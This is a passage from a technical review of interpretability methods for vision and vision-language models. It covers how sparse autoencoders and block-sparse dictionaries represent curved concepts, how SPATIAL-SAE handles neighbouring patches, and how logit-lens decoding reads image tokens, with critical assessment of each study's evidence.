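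Anyone who examined the twelve atoms separately would find detectors for particular headings, but no sign that they form a circle. They might also conclude that the SAE had missed the distinction between headings from 0° to 180° and the rest. A linear probe can separate the two groups perfectly, but the best single atom fires on only a sixth of the headings between 0° and 180°, which gives an AUROC of 0.58. Zhou's near/far relation showed a similar gap between probe and atoms. Either a manifold spread over many atoms or an SAE that had discarded most of the relation could explain that gap.

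### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues generalise the linear representation hypothesis by replacing its directions with manifolds. In their model, which they call an additive mixture of manifolds, an activation is a sum

*h* = *m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*ₛ

in which each *m* is a point on a different manifold and only a few of the many manifolds contribute to any one activation. The activation for a bicycle might be a point on a loop of headings, plus a point on a surface of colours, plus an ordinary "bicycle" direction. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, the model reduces to the original hypothesis. The researchers use it as an assumption that allows exact definitions, without claiming that real networks obey it.

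They distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold:

- In capture, the same small group of atoms reconstructs every point. The group has no more atoms than the manifold has dimensions, counting the dimensions it occupies in activation space.
- In shattering, different atoms cover different stretches of the manifold, with little overlap, like the twelve heading atoms.
- In dilution, many redundant atoms fire in overlapping combinations, and no small group reconstructs the whole manifold.

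Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling, similar to the way place cells jointly cover an animal's surroundings.

Suppose the manifold lies in an *n*-dimensional flat space, the dictionary contains *n* atoms that span exactly that space, and the dot product of any two atoms in the dictionary has an absolute value below 1/(2*n* − 1). A theorem shows that if the SAE's reconstruction error is small, an idealised decoder then captures the manifold with an error of about the same size. For a circle, *n* is 2 and the limit is 1/3, so the lines along any two atoms must be at least about 71° apart.

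The theorem does not prove that training finds such atoms. Its idealised decoder also replaces the trained encoder with a search that allows negative coefficients. Negative coefficients matter for the circle because two atoms with non-negative coefficients cover less than half of it unless a constant shifts the whole circle. The four atoms along the axes do reproduce it with non-negative coefficients, but opposite atoms have a dot product of −1, which the theorem rules out.

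To test the definitions, the researchers built 48 manifolds of eight types, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. They placed each in a random orientation in a 128-dimensional space, added four at a time, and trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms on the sums. Capture was best when the SAE could use about four atoms. With fewer, unrelated manifolds shared atoms, and with more, the SAE diluted each manifold. But four of these manifolds together occupy 10.5 dimensions on average, so four atoms can't reproduce them all exactly, and the best setting for capture was a compromise between accuracy and compactness.

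The SAEs trained on Llama-3.1-8B had 32,768 or 65,536 atoms and used five sparsity rules. Adding atoms kept improving the reconstruction of a manifold well past the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, so Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the SAEs were in the dilution regime. For calendar years, most SAEs had some atoms that responded to the last digit, and so fired once a decade, and others that responded to the decade.

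Their measure probably exaggerates the dilution somewhat. It selects atoms one at a time by how much of the remaining variance each direction explains, and removes that direction before the next selection. With the four atoms of the circle example, it would select one from each axis and then register no gain from adding their opposites. The variance explained would stay at 50%, the figure for two atoms, although all four together explain 100%. This could at most roughly double the number of atoms a manifold seems to need, so it's unlikely to account for the whole result.

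An SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry, whether or not it is diluted. When the researchers compared different SAEs trained on the same model, individual atoms matched poorly, but the coordinates that the SAEs jointly assigned to points on a given manifold matched well. This could explain some of the unstable atoms that Papadimitriou and colleagues found in CLIP and similar encoders. For example, rotating the four heading atoms by 45° changes every atom but leaves the dictionary equally exact.

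### Finding atoms that belong together

If the geometry survives in groups of atoms, one might recover it by working out which atoms form a group. Similar directions are a poor guide, since the 0° and 90° atoms are perpendicular. Bhalla and colleagues instead examine which atoms fire together, using the Ising model from physics. They record each atom as *s* = 1 if it is active and *s* = −1 if not, and fit

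*P*(*s*) ∝ exp(Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + Σ *f*ᵢ*s*ᵢ)

where the first sum runs over pairs of atoms. The number *f*ᵢ accounts for how often atom *i* fires overall. The coupling *J*ᵢⱼ is positive if two atoms tend to fire together once the model has accounted for all the others, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Capture should produce positive couplings within a group, shattering negative ones, and dilution a mixture. An algorithm then looks for groups with strong couplings of either sign.

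On the synthetic data, the couplings matched the true manifolds most clearly with about 8 to 16 active atoms. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers ran a small test on nine atoms, the three most relevant for each of colours, days and temperature. The couplings and a simpler measure of how often atoms fire together both separated the three sets, but the similarity of the atoms' directions did not. Without labels, the method also recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one that tracks the degree of measurement error in scientific text.

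The researchers describe this as a workaround. Atoms that take part in several manifolds blur the couplings, and the groups are least distinct under dilution, the regime the researchers found in practice.

### Dictionaries made of blocks

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, build the groups into the dictionary from the start. Their block-sparse featurizers (a featurizer is any method that splits activations into parts) divide the dictionary into blocks of *b* directions each. An active block contributes *z*ᵍ*D*ᵍ, where *D*ᵍ contains its directions and *z*ᵍ is a list of *b* coordinates, which can be positive or negative. The ideal code minimises

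½‖*h* − Σ *z*ᵍ*D*ᵍ‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

The penalty applies to activating a block but not to where the activation lies within it, so a heading of 45° is penalized no more than one of 0°. An ordinary SAE penalizes each active atom, and Fel and colleagues argue that tiling is the natural result of applying that penalty to a curved concept.

They derive this objective from a simple statistical model. Each block is off with probability 1 − π, and otherwise its coordinates are uniformly distributed in a ball of volume *V*. If the noise has variance σ², the most probable code minimises the objective with λ = σ² log((1 − π)*V*/π). The penalty for switching on a block is therefore larger for rarer concepts, and also for blocks with more coordinates if the ball's radius is large enough.

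Finding the exact minimum is impractical for large dictionaries, so the methods select blocks by the length of *z*ᵍ. The length is the right quantity because the axes within a block are arbitrary. A heading of 30° has coordinates (0.87, 0.5), or (1, 0) if one turns the axes by 30°, but the length is 1 in both cases. There are three variants:

- The vanilla version learns separate encoder and decoder weights and keeps the *k* longest blocks.
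- The Grassmannian version also keeps the *k* longest blocks, but makes the directions within each block perpendicular and reuses them as the encoder, apart from a single overall scale.
- The Group Lasso version shortens every block by a learned amount and removes those that reach zero. With a threshold of 1, the code (3, 4) has its length cut from 5 to 4 and becomes (2.4, 3.2). Training also penalises the total length of the blocks.

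Liao and colleagues' structured SAE for Qwen2.5-VL-7B also uses a group penalty, but it groups image patches instead of atoms, so each concept is still a single direction.

### Recovery when the answer is known

Fel and colleagues tested the method on sums of four factors drawn from 128, half of them straight and half curved. For each factor, they measured how much of its contribution a single block could reconstruct. For the ordinary SAE, they used as many atoms as the factor had dimensions. They also tested SMixAE and mixtures of factor analyzers (MFA), two earlier methods for text models that also use multidimensional units. MFA assigns each activation to one of many local regions.

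| Method | Average *R*² per factor | After changes by Fel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle that knows the true subspaces | 0.99 | – |
| Three block-sparse featurizers | 0.93–0.97 | – |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 | – |
| MFA | 0.38 | 0.88 |

This SAE allowed negative coefficients, so two of its atoms could have stored a circle exactly. A restriction to positive coefficients therefore can't explain its low score. The modified SMixAE allowed negative codes and selected the longest units separately for each activation instead of across a whole batch. The researchers kept MFA's learned subspaces but added several together, whereas the original MFA treats them as alternatives.

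The test strongly favours blocks because the researchers generated the data from the model that block sparsity assumes. They also reported each method at its best settings. For the vanilla version, these were four active blocks, which matches the true number of factors, and four dimensions per block, which is enough for any of the shapes. In a real network, nobody knows how many factors there are or how many dimensions each one needs.

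### How large should a block be?

Larger blocks always reconstruct activations better, so reconstruction error can't determine the right size. Fel and colleagues counted the bits needed to transmit an activation to within a fixed error. The total includes bits for which blocks are active, their coordinates, and the part of the activation they leave unexplained, plus a share of the bits needed to encode the dictionary.

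Blocks save the most bits in specifying which directions are selected. Choosing 16 blocks out of 4,096 takes about 148 bits. If each block has three directions, choosing the same 48 directions individually from 12,288 would take about 449 bits.

The researchers measured total description length on patch activations from the last layer of DINOv3, a vision encoder trained without captions. With an allowed error of 20% of the variance, Grassmannian blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions, and one-dimensional blocks did worse at every dictionary size and sparsity tested. These comparisons kept the number of blocks fixed, so a dictionary of three-dimensional blocks had three times as many directions as the SAE it was compared with. The total accounts for the extra directions, but an SAE with equally many would have been a closer match. The advantage also depends on the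 variant, since the best block size for the vanilla version was between one and three dimensions, and ordinary one-dimensional atoms were sometimes best.

The 20% limit comes from tests that reduced the precision of DINOv3's activations step by step. Image classification and segmentation hardly suffered at that level, but depth estimation kept 95% of its accuracy only when the error was about 10% or less. The stricter limit is therefore more appropriate for spatial content, and the paper reports similar results at that limit.

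Fel and colleagues also conclude that DINOv3's concepts are about three-dimensional on average. When they allowed 16 dimensions per block, the stable rank, one measure of how many dimensions a block uses, levelled off near 3. But the effective rank, which gives more weight to weak directions, was about 10 in the vanilla and Grassmannian versions. "Three-dimensional" therefore describes only the strongest variation within a block.

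No single block size will suit every concept. A block that is too small splits a concept's manifold across blocks, and one that is too large can merge concepts that often occur together, such as a bicycle's heading and its position on the road.

### Curves, shadow and light

InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, contains neurons that each respond to curved lines at a particular orientation. SAEs trained on the same network also split the orientations among different atoms. Fel and colleagues found a single 16-dimensional block that stays active at every orientation, and the activations within it trace a closed loop as a synthetic curve rotates through 360°.

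The loop's main components go round once, twice and three times per full turn, and carry 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance respectively. The double-speed component is the same for a curve and its 180° rotation, which may explain why some of the network's neurons respond to both. Each component occupies two dimensions, so these three alone occupy six, more than the two to four that the description-length analysis favoured in DINOv3.

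To test whether noise could produce the double- and triple-speed components, the researchers kept only the once-per-turn part of the block's input, replaced the rest with random noise of the same strength, and ran the result through the block. Each of the two components then carried only 0.04% of the variance, so noise can't explain them.

To study lighting, the researchers rendered twelve 3D models, including a bunny and a teapot, while moving a simulated sun. They then searched a DINOv3 dictionary of three-dimensional blocks for blocks that varied with the light across all twelve models. One block tracked how much sunlight reached the object, and another tracked the amount of cast shadow. The length of the first block's code followed the true brightness at every height of the sun.

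This shows that DINOv3 represents illumination separately from object identity. It is weaker evidence for a manifold, because the length is a single number, and one SAE atom could in principle track brightness equally well. The block's other coordinates appear to order patches by how brightly lit they are, but the paper shows this only in pictures. It also doesn't report testing the two blocks on new objects or checking how an SAE represents the same renders.

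Blocks also detected ImageNet classes better than single atoms did, but the researchers used the class labels to fit a direction within each block, which isn't possible with a single atom. Linear probes on the block codes beat probes on the raw activations at classification but did slightly worse at segmentation and depth, the two tasks that depend on layout.

### Steering along a curve

If a concept lies on a curve, an intervention should follow the curve. On a circle of headings, the midpoint of the straight line from 0° to 120° is only half as far from the centre as any real heading, and the line from 0° to 180° passes through the centre, where there is no heading. Short straight steps do much less harm. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint between two neighbours is still at 90% of the radius.

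*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares the two routes in a visual world model, a network that predicts the next frame of a game in which a car climbs a hill. When the researchers moved the activation in a straight line between the codes for two car positions, the car jumped to the end point, but when they followed a curve fitted to real activations, it moved smoothly up the hill. The paper reports similar jumps from straight-line steering in language models.

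Fel and colleagues steered within blocks of SDXL, a text-to-image model. They asked for a picture of a pretzel, a hat, a man or coffee, and set the matching block to a grid of values taken from, or fitted to, real activations. The pictures kept their subject while its appearance changed, and nearby values gave similar pictures, but the grid had no axes that a person could name. This is the best evidence that a model uses the coordinates within a block, although the paper gives only examples and doesn't measure how often steering works or how much it degrades the images.

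### Naming a manifold and checking that it is real

A block needs more explanation than an atom. The length of its code indicates how strongly the concept is present, and a name such as "heading" may be enough to describe that, but the researcher must also work out what varies within the block. Because the block's axes are arbitrary, Fel and colleagues apply PCA to its contributions and display the first three coordinates as red, green and blue over the image. In one DINOv3 block, the colors change gradually from cabbage leaves to cauliflower florets. However, PCA orders the axes by variance, so each axis may not correspond to a single property.

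Using a named subspace and coordinates within it helps describe content that is hard to put into words. The name identifies the variable and the coordinates give its value, so an entry in Chalmers' thought log could be "bicycle, heading 30°", without a separate proposition for each angle.

Smooth colours do not prove that a manifold is real, because colour is a continuous function of the code and similar codes receive similar colours whatever the block contains. PCA plots can also mislead, because the first two components often form an arch when similarity between activations falls with distance along some scale, even if the activations vary in many other dimensions.

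Even a closed loop may owe little to training. A curve turned through 360° ends as the same picture it started as, so its activations form a closed loop in any deterministic network, including one with random weights. Luo and colleagues' results with random networks suggest that running the same analysis on an untrained copy of InceptionV1 would address this, which the noise test doesn't. The InceptionV1 block is still informative because a dictionary trained to reconstruct the network's activations placed all the orientations in one unit.

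The interpolation test for map-like codes would also give stronger evidence here if inserting the activations that the curve predicts for left-out headings made the model's output match those headings.

### Tests on vision-language models

No one appears to have published a test of block-sparse featurizers on a VLM. The evidence for them comes from the vision-only models InceptionV1 and DINOv3 and from the image generator SDXL. Bhalla and colleagues' results on dilution come from the text-only Llama-3.1-8B.

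The closest work is by Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026), in *Through the LENS*, who applied MFA to LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They divided the activations at each of three layers into 8,192 neighbourhoods. Each has a centre μ and ten directions, *W*, along which its members vary:

*h* = μ + *Wz* + noise

Moving activations towards a neighbourhood's centre steered model outputs more effectively in most conditions than adding a difference of averages or using VL-SAE, an SAE built for images and text together. In one LLaVA test, this method scored 5.7 times as high as VL-SAE.

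The steering results show that regions of activation space can be useful units in a VLM. They don't show that the models represent continuous quantities as manifolds, because steering towards a neighbourhood's centre removes the differences between its members instead of moving along them. The naming step also has a familiar weakness. The researchers recorded each patch's row and column but gave the naming model only a crop around the patch, so it would probably name a "left edge" neighbourhood after whatever the crops contained.

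MFA also assumes that each activation comes from one neighbourhood, whereas the additive model assumes that it is a sum. MFA could need up to 120 neighbourhoods to cover every combination of twelve heading ranges and ten colour ranges, though the ten directions within each neighbourhood would reduce that number. A block dictionary could use one block for heading and one for colour. Adding MFA's subspaces together raised its score from 0.38 to 0.88 on synthetic data, so the same change might be worth trying on the neighbourhoods from LLaVA and Qwen3-VL.

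*Capsule Lens* (2026) steers between the centres of concept regions in both textual and visual representations. Its results are individual examples, such as giving "cell" its programming sense in the text model Qwen2.5-1.5B.

The spatial IDs that Kang and colleagues extracted would make a good first test for block dictionaries. Up to about half of the variance in these IDs lay outside a flat grid, possibly because the IDs lie on a curved surface. A researcher could train a block dictionary on the activations of object words, then check whether one block stays active wherever the object is and whether its coordinates put the positions in the right order. This might fail, because Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity is the wrong assumption for language, and an object word is a text token even when its location information came from an image.

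## Neighbouring patches and spatially aware dictionaries

A block dictionary groups directions within a single activation, but like an ordinary SAE it encodes each patch separately. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) show in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that the usual training loss ignores the arrangement of patches that makes up an image's layout, and they propose a dictionary that takes neighbouring patches into account.

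### Shuffling the patches

The loss of an ordinary patch-level SAE adds up one cost per patch:

loss = Σᵢ [‖*h*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ*D*‖² + λ*R*(*z*ᵢ)]

Here *h*ᵢ is the activation of patch *i*, *z*ᵢ is its code (the list of atom coefficients), *D* is the dictionary and *R* is the sparsity penalty. Because the loss is a sum over patches, shuffling the patches of an image and their codes in the same way doesn't change it.

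An example picture has four patches, with sky in the top row and grass in the bottom row. Each sky patch has the activation (3, 0) and each grass patch has (0, 3). The dictionary contains the atoms "sky" (1, 0) and "grass" (0, 1). With an L1 penalty and λ = 1, the best coefficient for each patch is 2.5, giving a squared error of 0.25 and a penalty of 2.5. The total loss for the four patches is 11. Swapping the two right-hand patches turns the picture into a checkerboard.

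| Layout | Top row | Bottom row | SAE loss | Squared differences between neighbours' codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | sky, sky | grass, grass | 11 | 25 |
| Right-hand patches exchanged | sky, grass | grass, sky | 11 | 50 |

The last column adds up the differences for the four pairs of patches that share a side. Each pair of sky and grass contributes 2.5² + 2.5² = 12.5, and the checkerboard has four such pairs while the original has two. An ordinary SAE's loss has no term comparing neighbouring patches, and Mencattini and colleagues trained their ordinary SAEs on shuffled batches of 4,096 patches.

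In probabilistic terms, if the squared error corresponds to random noise, the sparsity penalty corresponds to a prior over the codes proportional to exp(−λΣ*R*(*z*ᵢ)). This prior is a product with one factor per patch, so it treats the codes of different patches as independent. Mencattini and colleagues think this assumption helps to explain a common fault, in which a concept splits across several atoms and its heat map has holes inside the object.

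The learned codes can still be dependent under an independent prior. Two neighbouring patches with similar activations will usually get similar codes because the same encoder processes both, but the loss does not penalise differences between their codes.

### Atoms for position

The shuffle rearranges activations after the vision encoder has computed them, so they keep any position information the encoder added. An SAE can therefore still learn atoms for position, such as one for the left edge, without receiving a patch's row or column.

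In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) found such atoms in DINOv2. Their SAE had 32,000 atoms, about eight of them active per token. In their setup, DINOv2 produces 261 tokens per image: 256 for patches, one for the whole image and four "registers", extra tokens that belong to no patch. For each atom, they used entropy to measure how widely its activation spread over these tokens. An atom that fires equally on all 261 tokens has an entropy of about 8 bits, while one that fires equally on only the 16 patches of a single column has 4 bits. Most atoms had high entropy, but some consistently fired in a narrow part of the grid, such as the left or the bottom.

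Three other atoms were exceptions to the usual sparsity. They fired fairly weakly across the entire dataset and indicated whether a token was on the left, on the right or at the bottom. Fel and colleagues also report that position information shrinks to about two dimensions in DINOv2's later layers. Three atoms are enough to cover a plane, as with the circle of headings, so these three might work together as coordinates.

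A narrow footprint doesn't prove that an atom encodes position. Photographs tend to have sky at the top and ground at the bottom, so an atom for grass would also fire mostly in the lower rows. Fel and colleagues mention such data biases as one possible explanation for the position-specific atoms. A blank-image control would help to distinguish atoms that encode position from atoms that encode content usually found in one part of the image.

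### Do neighbouring activations depend on each other?

An independent prior would do little harm if neighbouring activations were unrelated. To test this in DINOv2, Mencattini and colleagues measured how much of a patch's activation its neighbours could explain, and compared this with a control that used an equal number of random patches from the same image. The control matters because patches of one photograph share features such as the type of scene, so even distant patches partly explain each other. The true neighbours explained more, and the difference must come from the layout. Nearby patches were also more similar than distant ones at every layer.

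Some of the extra part could come from position codes, because neighbouring places have similar codes whatever the image shows. When the researchers averaged the activations at each position over many images and plotted the results, the averages still formed a recognisable grid, which suggests that position matters. Subtracting these averages before the test would remove the effect. Position is unlikely to explain all of the extra part, since Fel and colleagues found that the patches of an image still formed a smooth, connected set after they removed position.

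### A smooth part and a local part

The proposed dictionary, called SPATIAL-SAE, splits each patch's code into a smooth part *s*, which the patch should share with its neighbours, and a local part *r*, for whatever is specific to the patch. It keeps the linear representation hypothesis but adds the assumption that neighbouring codes depend on each other. Training minimises

½Σ‖*h*ᵢ − (*s*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ)*D*‖² + λₛΣ‖*s*ᵢ‖₁ + λᵣΣ‖*r*ᵢ‖₁ + (μ/2)[Σ‖*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ‖² + κΣ‖*r*ᵢ‖² − Σ‖*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ‖²]

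where the sums with both *i* and *j* run over pairs of neighbouring patches.

- The first term rewards accurate reconstruction from the two parts together.
- The two λ terms reward using few atoms in each part.
- The first term in the square brackets rewards neighbours for having the same smooth code.
- The last two terms reward local codes that are small and differ from their neighbours. Without the κ term, the loss could fall without limit as the local codes grew. The size of κ depends only on the grid.

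For the four-patch picture, κ is 4. The next table gives the bracketed terms when one atom fires with a coefficient of 1 on some of the patches.

| Where the atom fires | Cost in the smooth part | Cost in the local part |
|---|---|---|
| All four patches | 0 | 16 |
| Top row | 2 | 6 |
| Two opposite corners | 4 | 4 |
| One patch | 2 | 2 |

An atom that covers the whole picture incurs no penalty in the smooth part and a large one in the local part, so training pushes large regions into the smooth part. When μ is 0, the patches are independent again.

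The encoder follows the same division. It computes a patch's smooth code only from the 12 patches within two steps on the grid, excluding the patch itself. It then subtracts the smooth code's reconstruction from the patch's activation and encodes the remainder as the local part, using a separate set of atoms. In the TopK version, 14 of the 16 active atoms belong to the smooth part and two to the local part. If a cup fills a single patch, the SAE can therefore use that patch's own activation to choose only two atoms. The other 14 depend on the surrounding patches, although attention in the vision encoder may have carried some information about the cup there.

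### More coherent regions at a cost

Mencattini and colleagues first tested SPATIAL-SAE on synthetic data with known concepts, some spread over smooth regions and others confined to small spots. They report that it recovered the concepts better than an ordinary SAE in 288 of 300 settings across four sparsity rules. It did better in every setting with TopK or BatchTopK, in 98.7% of those with JumpReLU and in 85.7% of those with ReLU.

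These comparisons favour SPATIAL-SAE because it received the smooth and local parts of the data separately, while the ordinary SAE received only their sum. No real network supplies them separately. The researchers measured this advantage in a further test with 159 settings. In 98% of them, access to the separate parts alone improved the F1 score for where concepts fire. Adding the spatial penalty improved the score again in 91% of settings at the lowest penalty strength and 79% at the highest. The 288 wins therefore reflect both the penalty and the separate inputs.

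On DINOv2, the encoder has to estimate both parts itself. The researchers used ADE20K, a set of photographs with every pixel labelled as a class such as "wall" or "car". For each class, they found the atom that best matched the labelled region and divided its F1 score by that of a linear probe. With TopK, SPATIAL-SAE raised this normalised F1 from 57.5% to 65.4%. It also raised region coherence, which compares the similarity of codes within and between labelled regions at equal distances, from 15.5 to 25.9. Claude Haiku 4.5, without being told which method had produced each heat map, rated SPATIAL-SAE's higher under all four sparsity rules. The gains also held on a second dataset, COCO-Stuff, without further tuning.

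The cost in reconstruction is large. The table gives results for TopK at different numbers of active atoms.

| Dictionary | Active atoms per patch | Variance explained | Normalised F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 8 | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| Ordinary SAE | 16 | 70.4% | 57.5% |
| SPATIAL-SAE | 16 | 52.4% | 65.4% |
| SPATIAL-SAE | 64 | 61.1% | 61.0% |

With 16 active atoms, SPATIAL-SAE leaves almost half of the variance unexplained. It needs 64 to explain as much as an ordinary SAE does with eight, and its lead in F1 then shrinks to three points, not much more than the variation between training runs. Mencattini and colleagues reply that reconstruction is the wrong goal, because the dictionary that reconstructs best may use atoms that mix several concepts. That defence is reasonable if the aim is to name regions, but weaker if the unexplained part contains the layout.

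### What smoothing might remove

The loss is greatest for fine patterns. Mencattini and colleagues split the activations by spatial frequency, which is low for a pattern that changes slowly across the grid and high for one that changes from patch to patch. The ordinary SAE's lead in *R*² was 0.11 at low frequencies and 0.37 at high ones. They say that "concepts do not live" at high frequencies, because the labelled regions contain little of them. The share of variation at the highest frequencies is more than four times as large in an ordinary SAE's codes as in the labelled regions.

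But labelled regions are a poor guide to what spatial reasoning needs. Large regions such as road and sky cover most of a street scene, while a thin pole, a distant cup or the gap between two objects may occupy only one or two patches. Fel and colleagues found that the 50 atoms that matter most for segmentation in DINOv2 all fire along the outlines of objects. An outline is a narrow line of patches, so the activations of these atoms change abruptly from one patch to the next. This gives a reason to expect useful atoms at high spatial frequencies.

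SPATIAL-SAE has a local part for this kind of content, and the ablations suggest that it is useful. In one, the researchers removed the local part and applied the smoothness penalty to the whole code. At the penalty strength they chose, the full version's normalised F1 was 6.1 points higher, averaged over 14 matched comparisons. But the full version explained slightly less variance, so the local part improved the match with labelled concepts without recovering the lost detail.

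Another ablation varied the penalty's strength. The table gives median changes in percentage points, except for coherence, which has its own scale. These tests used a simpler encoder that computes the smooth code from the patch itself.

| Change in μ | Variance explained | Normalised F1 | Region coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.001 | −5.5 | +6.5 | +2.5 |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | −25.9 | +6.8 | +0.1 |
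| 0.01 to 0.1 | −27.9 | −43.1 | +16.0 |

Coherence rises most in the last step, in which the dictionary loses most of its match with the labelled concepts, so a nearly useless dictionary can still have a high coherence score. The first step, up to the strength the researchers chose, lowers explained variance by only 5.5 points. Replacing the simpler encoder with the one that looks only at neighbours lowers it by about 2.6 more. The difference between SPATIAL-SAE and the ordinary SAE is 18 points, so other choices, such as dividing the atoms into two sets, probably contribute too.

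None of these tests measures edges, small objects or location directly, and region coherence leaves out the patches on the boundaries between regions. It would be more informative to compute F1 separately for small and large objects, and to train location probes on both the reconstruction and the part it leaves out. Until someone does this, the high-frequency loss is a reason to think fine layout may be missing, and the better region maps don't rule that out.

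### Atoms that describe the whole image

Smoothing a heat map makes sense only if an atom fires at the place it describes. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) tested this for SAEs on three CLIP encoders. For each atom, they took the five images that activated it most and cut two crops from each, offset diagonally by one patch, so that nearly all the content was the same in both. They then calculated how far the atom's activation had moved relative to that content, as a fraction of the grid's diagonal. An atom that follows the content scores close to 0.

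Most atoms had low scores, which the researchers interpret as local scope. A smaller group had high scores, and their activations jumped to other places after the tiny shift. In the 336-pixel encoder, the version of CLIP that LLaVA-1.5 uses, 22,323 atoms were local and 10,445 were global. The global atoms fired mostly on a few patches with unusually long vectors, which earlier work had linked to information about the whole image, so a heat map of a global atom is weak evidence of where anything is.

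The score doesn't separate atoms for content from atoms for position. When the crop shifts, an atom for position stays at the same place on the grid, so it moves one diagonal step relative to the content. In the smallest encoder, the crops share a grid of 13 by 13 patches, so such an atom scores 1/13, or about 0.08. This is below the 0.14 cut-off for local scope, so an atom that depends only on position would count as local. The same is true of the other two encoders.

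Ro and colleagues also removed each group of atoms from the patch vectors and trained linear probes on what remained. Segmentation scores measure overlap with the true regions, so higher is better, while lower is better for depth error.

| CLIP encoder | Atoms removed | Segmentation score | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | None | 25.9 | 0.884 |
| B/16 | Global | 26.0 | 0.862 |
| B/16 | Local | 11.7 | 0.948 |
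| L/14, 336 pixels | None | 24.9 | 0.806 |
| L/14, 336 pixels | Global | 24.0 | 0.789 |
| L/14, 336 pixels | Local | 15.5 | 0.883 |

The local atoms contain much of the information these two tasks need, and Ro and colleagues found the same pattern in DINOv2, SigLIP 2 and DeiT3, an encoder trained on labelled images. But the comparison is uneven because the local group is more than twice as large as the other in both CLIP encoders. Removing random groups of equal size would show how much of the performance loss is due to the atoms' scope rather than their number. The results for image classification were less clear, because removing either group improved accuracy in the 336-pixel encoder.

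Fel and colleagues found further atoms in DINOv2 whose heat maps are easy to misread. Hundreds fired only on the registers and responded to properties of the whole picture, such as lighting or motion blur. Others, which they call "Elsewhere" atoms, fired on nearly everything except a particular object. One fired all around a rabbit but not on it, and stopped firing when the researchers removed the rabbit from the picture. Its heat map is a large, coherent region, which anyone who named the atom "rabbit" would mistake for the rabbit's location.

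An atom's map may also depend on the training run. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained SAEs on DINOv2 and SigLIP from different random seeds and matched their atoms by direction. Matched atoms can point the same way yet fire on different parts of an image. Li removed one atom and, separately, its match, and counted the removals as equivalent if their effects on the encoder's output differed by at most half the size of the first effect. Depending on the layer, encoder and dictionary size, 12–70% of matched pairs met this criterion, but none did when the second SAE had random directions.

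### From regions to relations

Suppose a dictionary gives two maps for the picture of the table, one covering exactly the cup and the other exactly the book. A researcher can tell that the cup is to the left of the book only by comparing the two maps, much as a linear probe can compute "left of" from two stored positions. The dictionary can produce both maps without any coefficient at any patch representing the relation.

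SPATIAL-SAE's penalty doesn't particularly encourage the dictionary to represent such relations. It compares each atom's coefficient with that of the same atom at neighbouring patches, so it never connects "cup" at one place with "book" at another. It also doesn't distinguish left from right. Mencattini and colleagues prove that their objective stays the same under any rearrangement that preserves which patches are neighbours, such as mirroring the grid. Mirroring the activations and codes of the picture of the table therefore moves the book to the left of the cup without changing the loss. The encoder receives the relative positions of the neighbours it uses, so it could treat left and right differently, but the spatial penalty doesn't reward this.

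An atom could still represent a relation that an earlier layer had already computed. To look for such an atom, a researcher could keep the cup in place and move the book from the cup's right to its left. In a pure region map, the coefficients at the book's old and new patches would change, but those at the cup's patches would not. If an atom at the cup's patches switched on or off instead, and did so with other objects and at other places in the image, it would be a candidate for "left of". The test needs those variations because attention can also carry information to the cup's patches about the book's position in the image, such as its being near the left edge, rather than its relation to the cup.

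## Decoding activations into words, pictures and maps

The atoms in a dictionary are only numbered, so a researcher still has to name each one. Decoders avoid that step by turning activations directly into something a person can read, such as a word, a picture or a depth map. The form of the output limits what it can express, and the output can include information the decoder learned in training, which a reader could mistake for content of the activation.

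| Method | What goes in | What comes out | A common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | One image token's activation | Words from the model's vocabulary | It gives punctuation, or a likely next word |
| Nearest text | One image token's activation and a store of text activations | Words or captions | The caption adds details the activation lacks |
| Image reconstruction | All patch vectors from a layer | A picture | The decoder fills in missing detail |
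| Dense decoder | Patch vectors, often from several layers | A depth or class for every pixel | The decoder computes the map itself |
| Representational similarity analysis | Activations for many inputs | A correlation with a predicted pattern | Something other than location makes neighbours similar |

### From image tokens to words

At the end of a VLM, the score of each vocabulary entry *v* is the dot product of the last token's activation with that entry's vector, *u*(*v*). The logit lens applies the same rule to other tokens and earlier layers. For the activation *h* of an image token at some layer,

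score(*v*) = *u*(*v*) · *h*

and the researcher lists the entries with the highest scores. It isn't obvious that this should work, because training never asks LLaVA to predict a word at an image token.

Neo and colleagues tried the lens on LLaVA-1.5 with 170 photographs of large objects. At the best layer for each photograph (about the 26th of 33), an average of 23.7% of the tokens over the object decoded to the name of its class. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the figure was 6.5%. Choosing the best layer for each photograph inflates these numbers, but counting only class names lowers them, because tokens can decode to other words that describe the object. Tokens on a patterned sweater, for example, decoded to "diam" (probably the start of "diamond") and "cross", which describe the pattern.

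Some words had little to do with their patch. In a picture of apples, number words appeared at background tokens. Replacing those tokens with an average token didn't change the model's description, and the number words still appeared, so they may be a by-product of the language model's processing.

*Encoded but Unused* (2026) also found that words appear late. LLaVA's image tokens covering a plate decoded to "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers onward. Near the final layers, image tokens can again become harder to decode into meaningful words. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports that image tokens in layers 26–28 mostly decoded to commas, articles and prepositions. After removal of a component associated with text in general, the same tokens decoded to words such as "bench" and "refrigerator".

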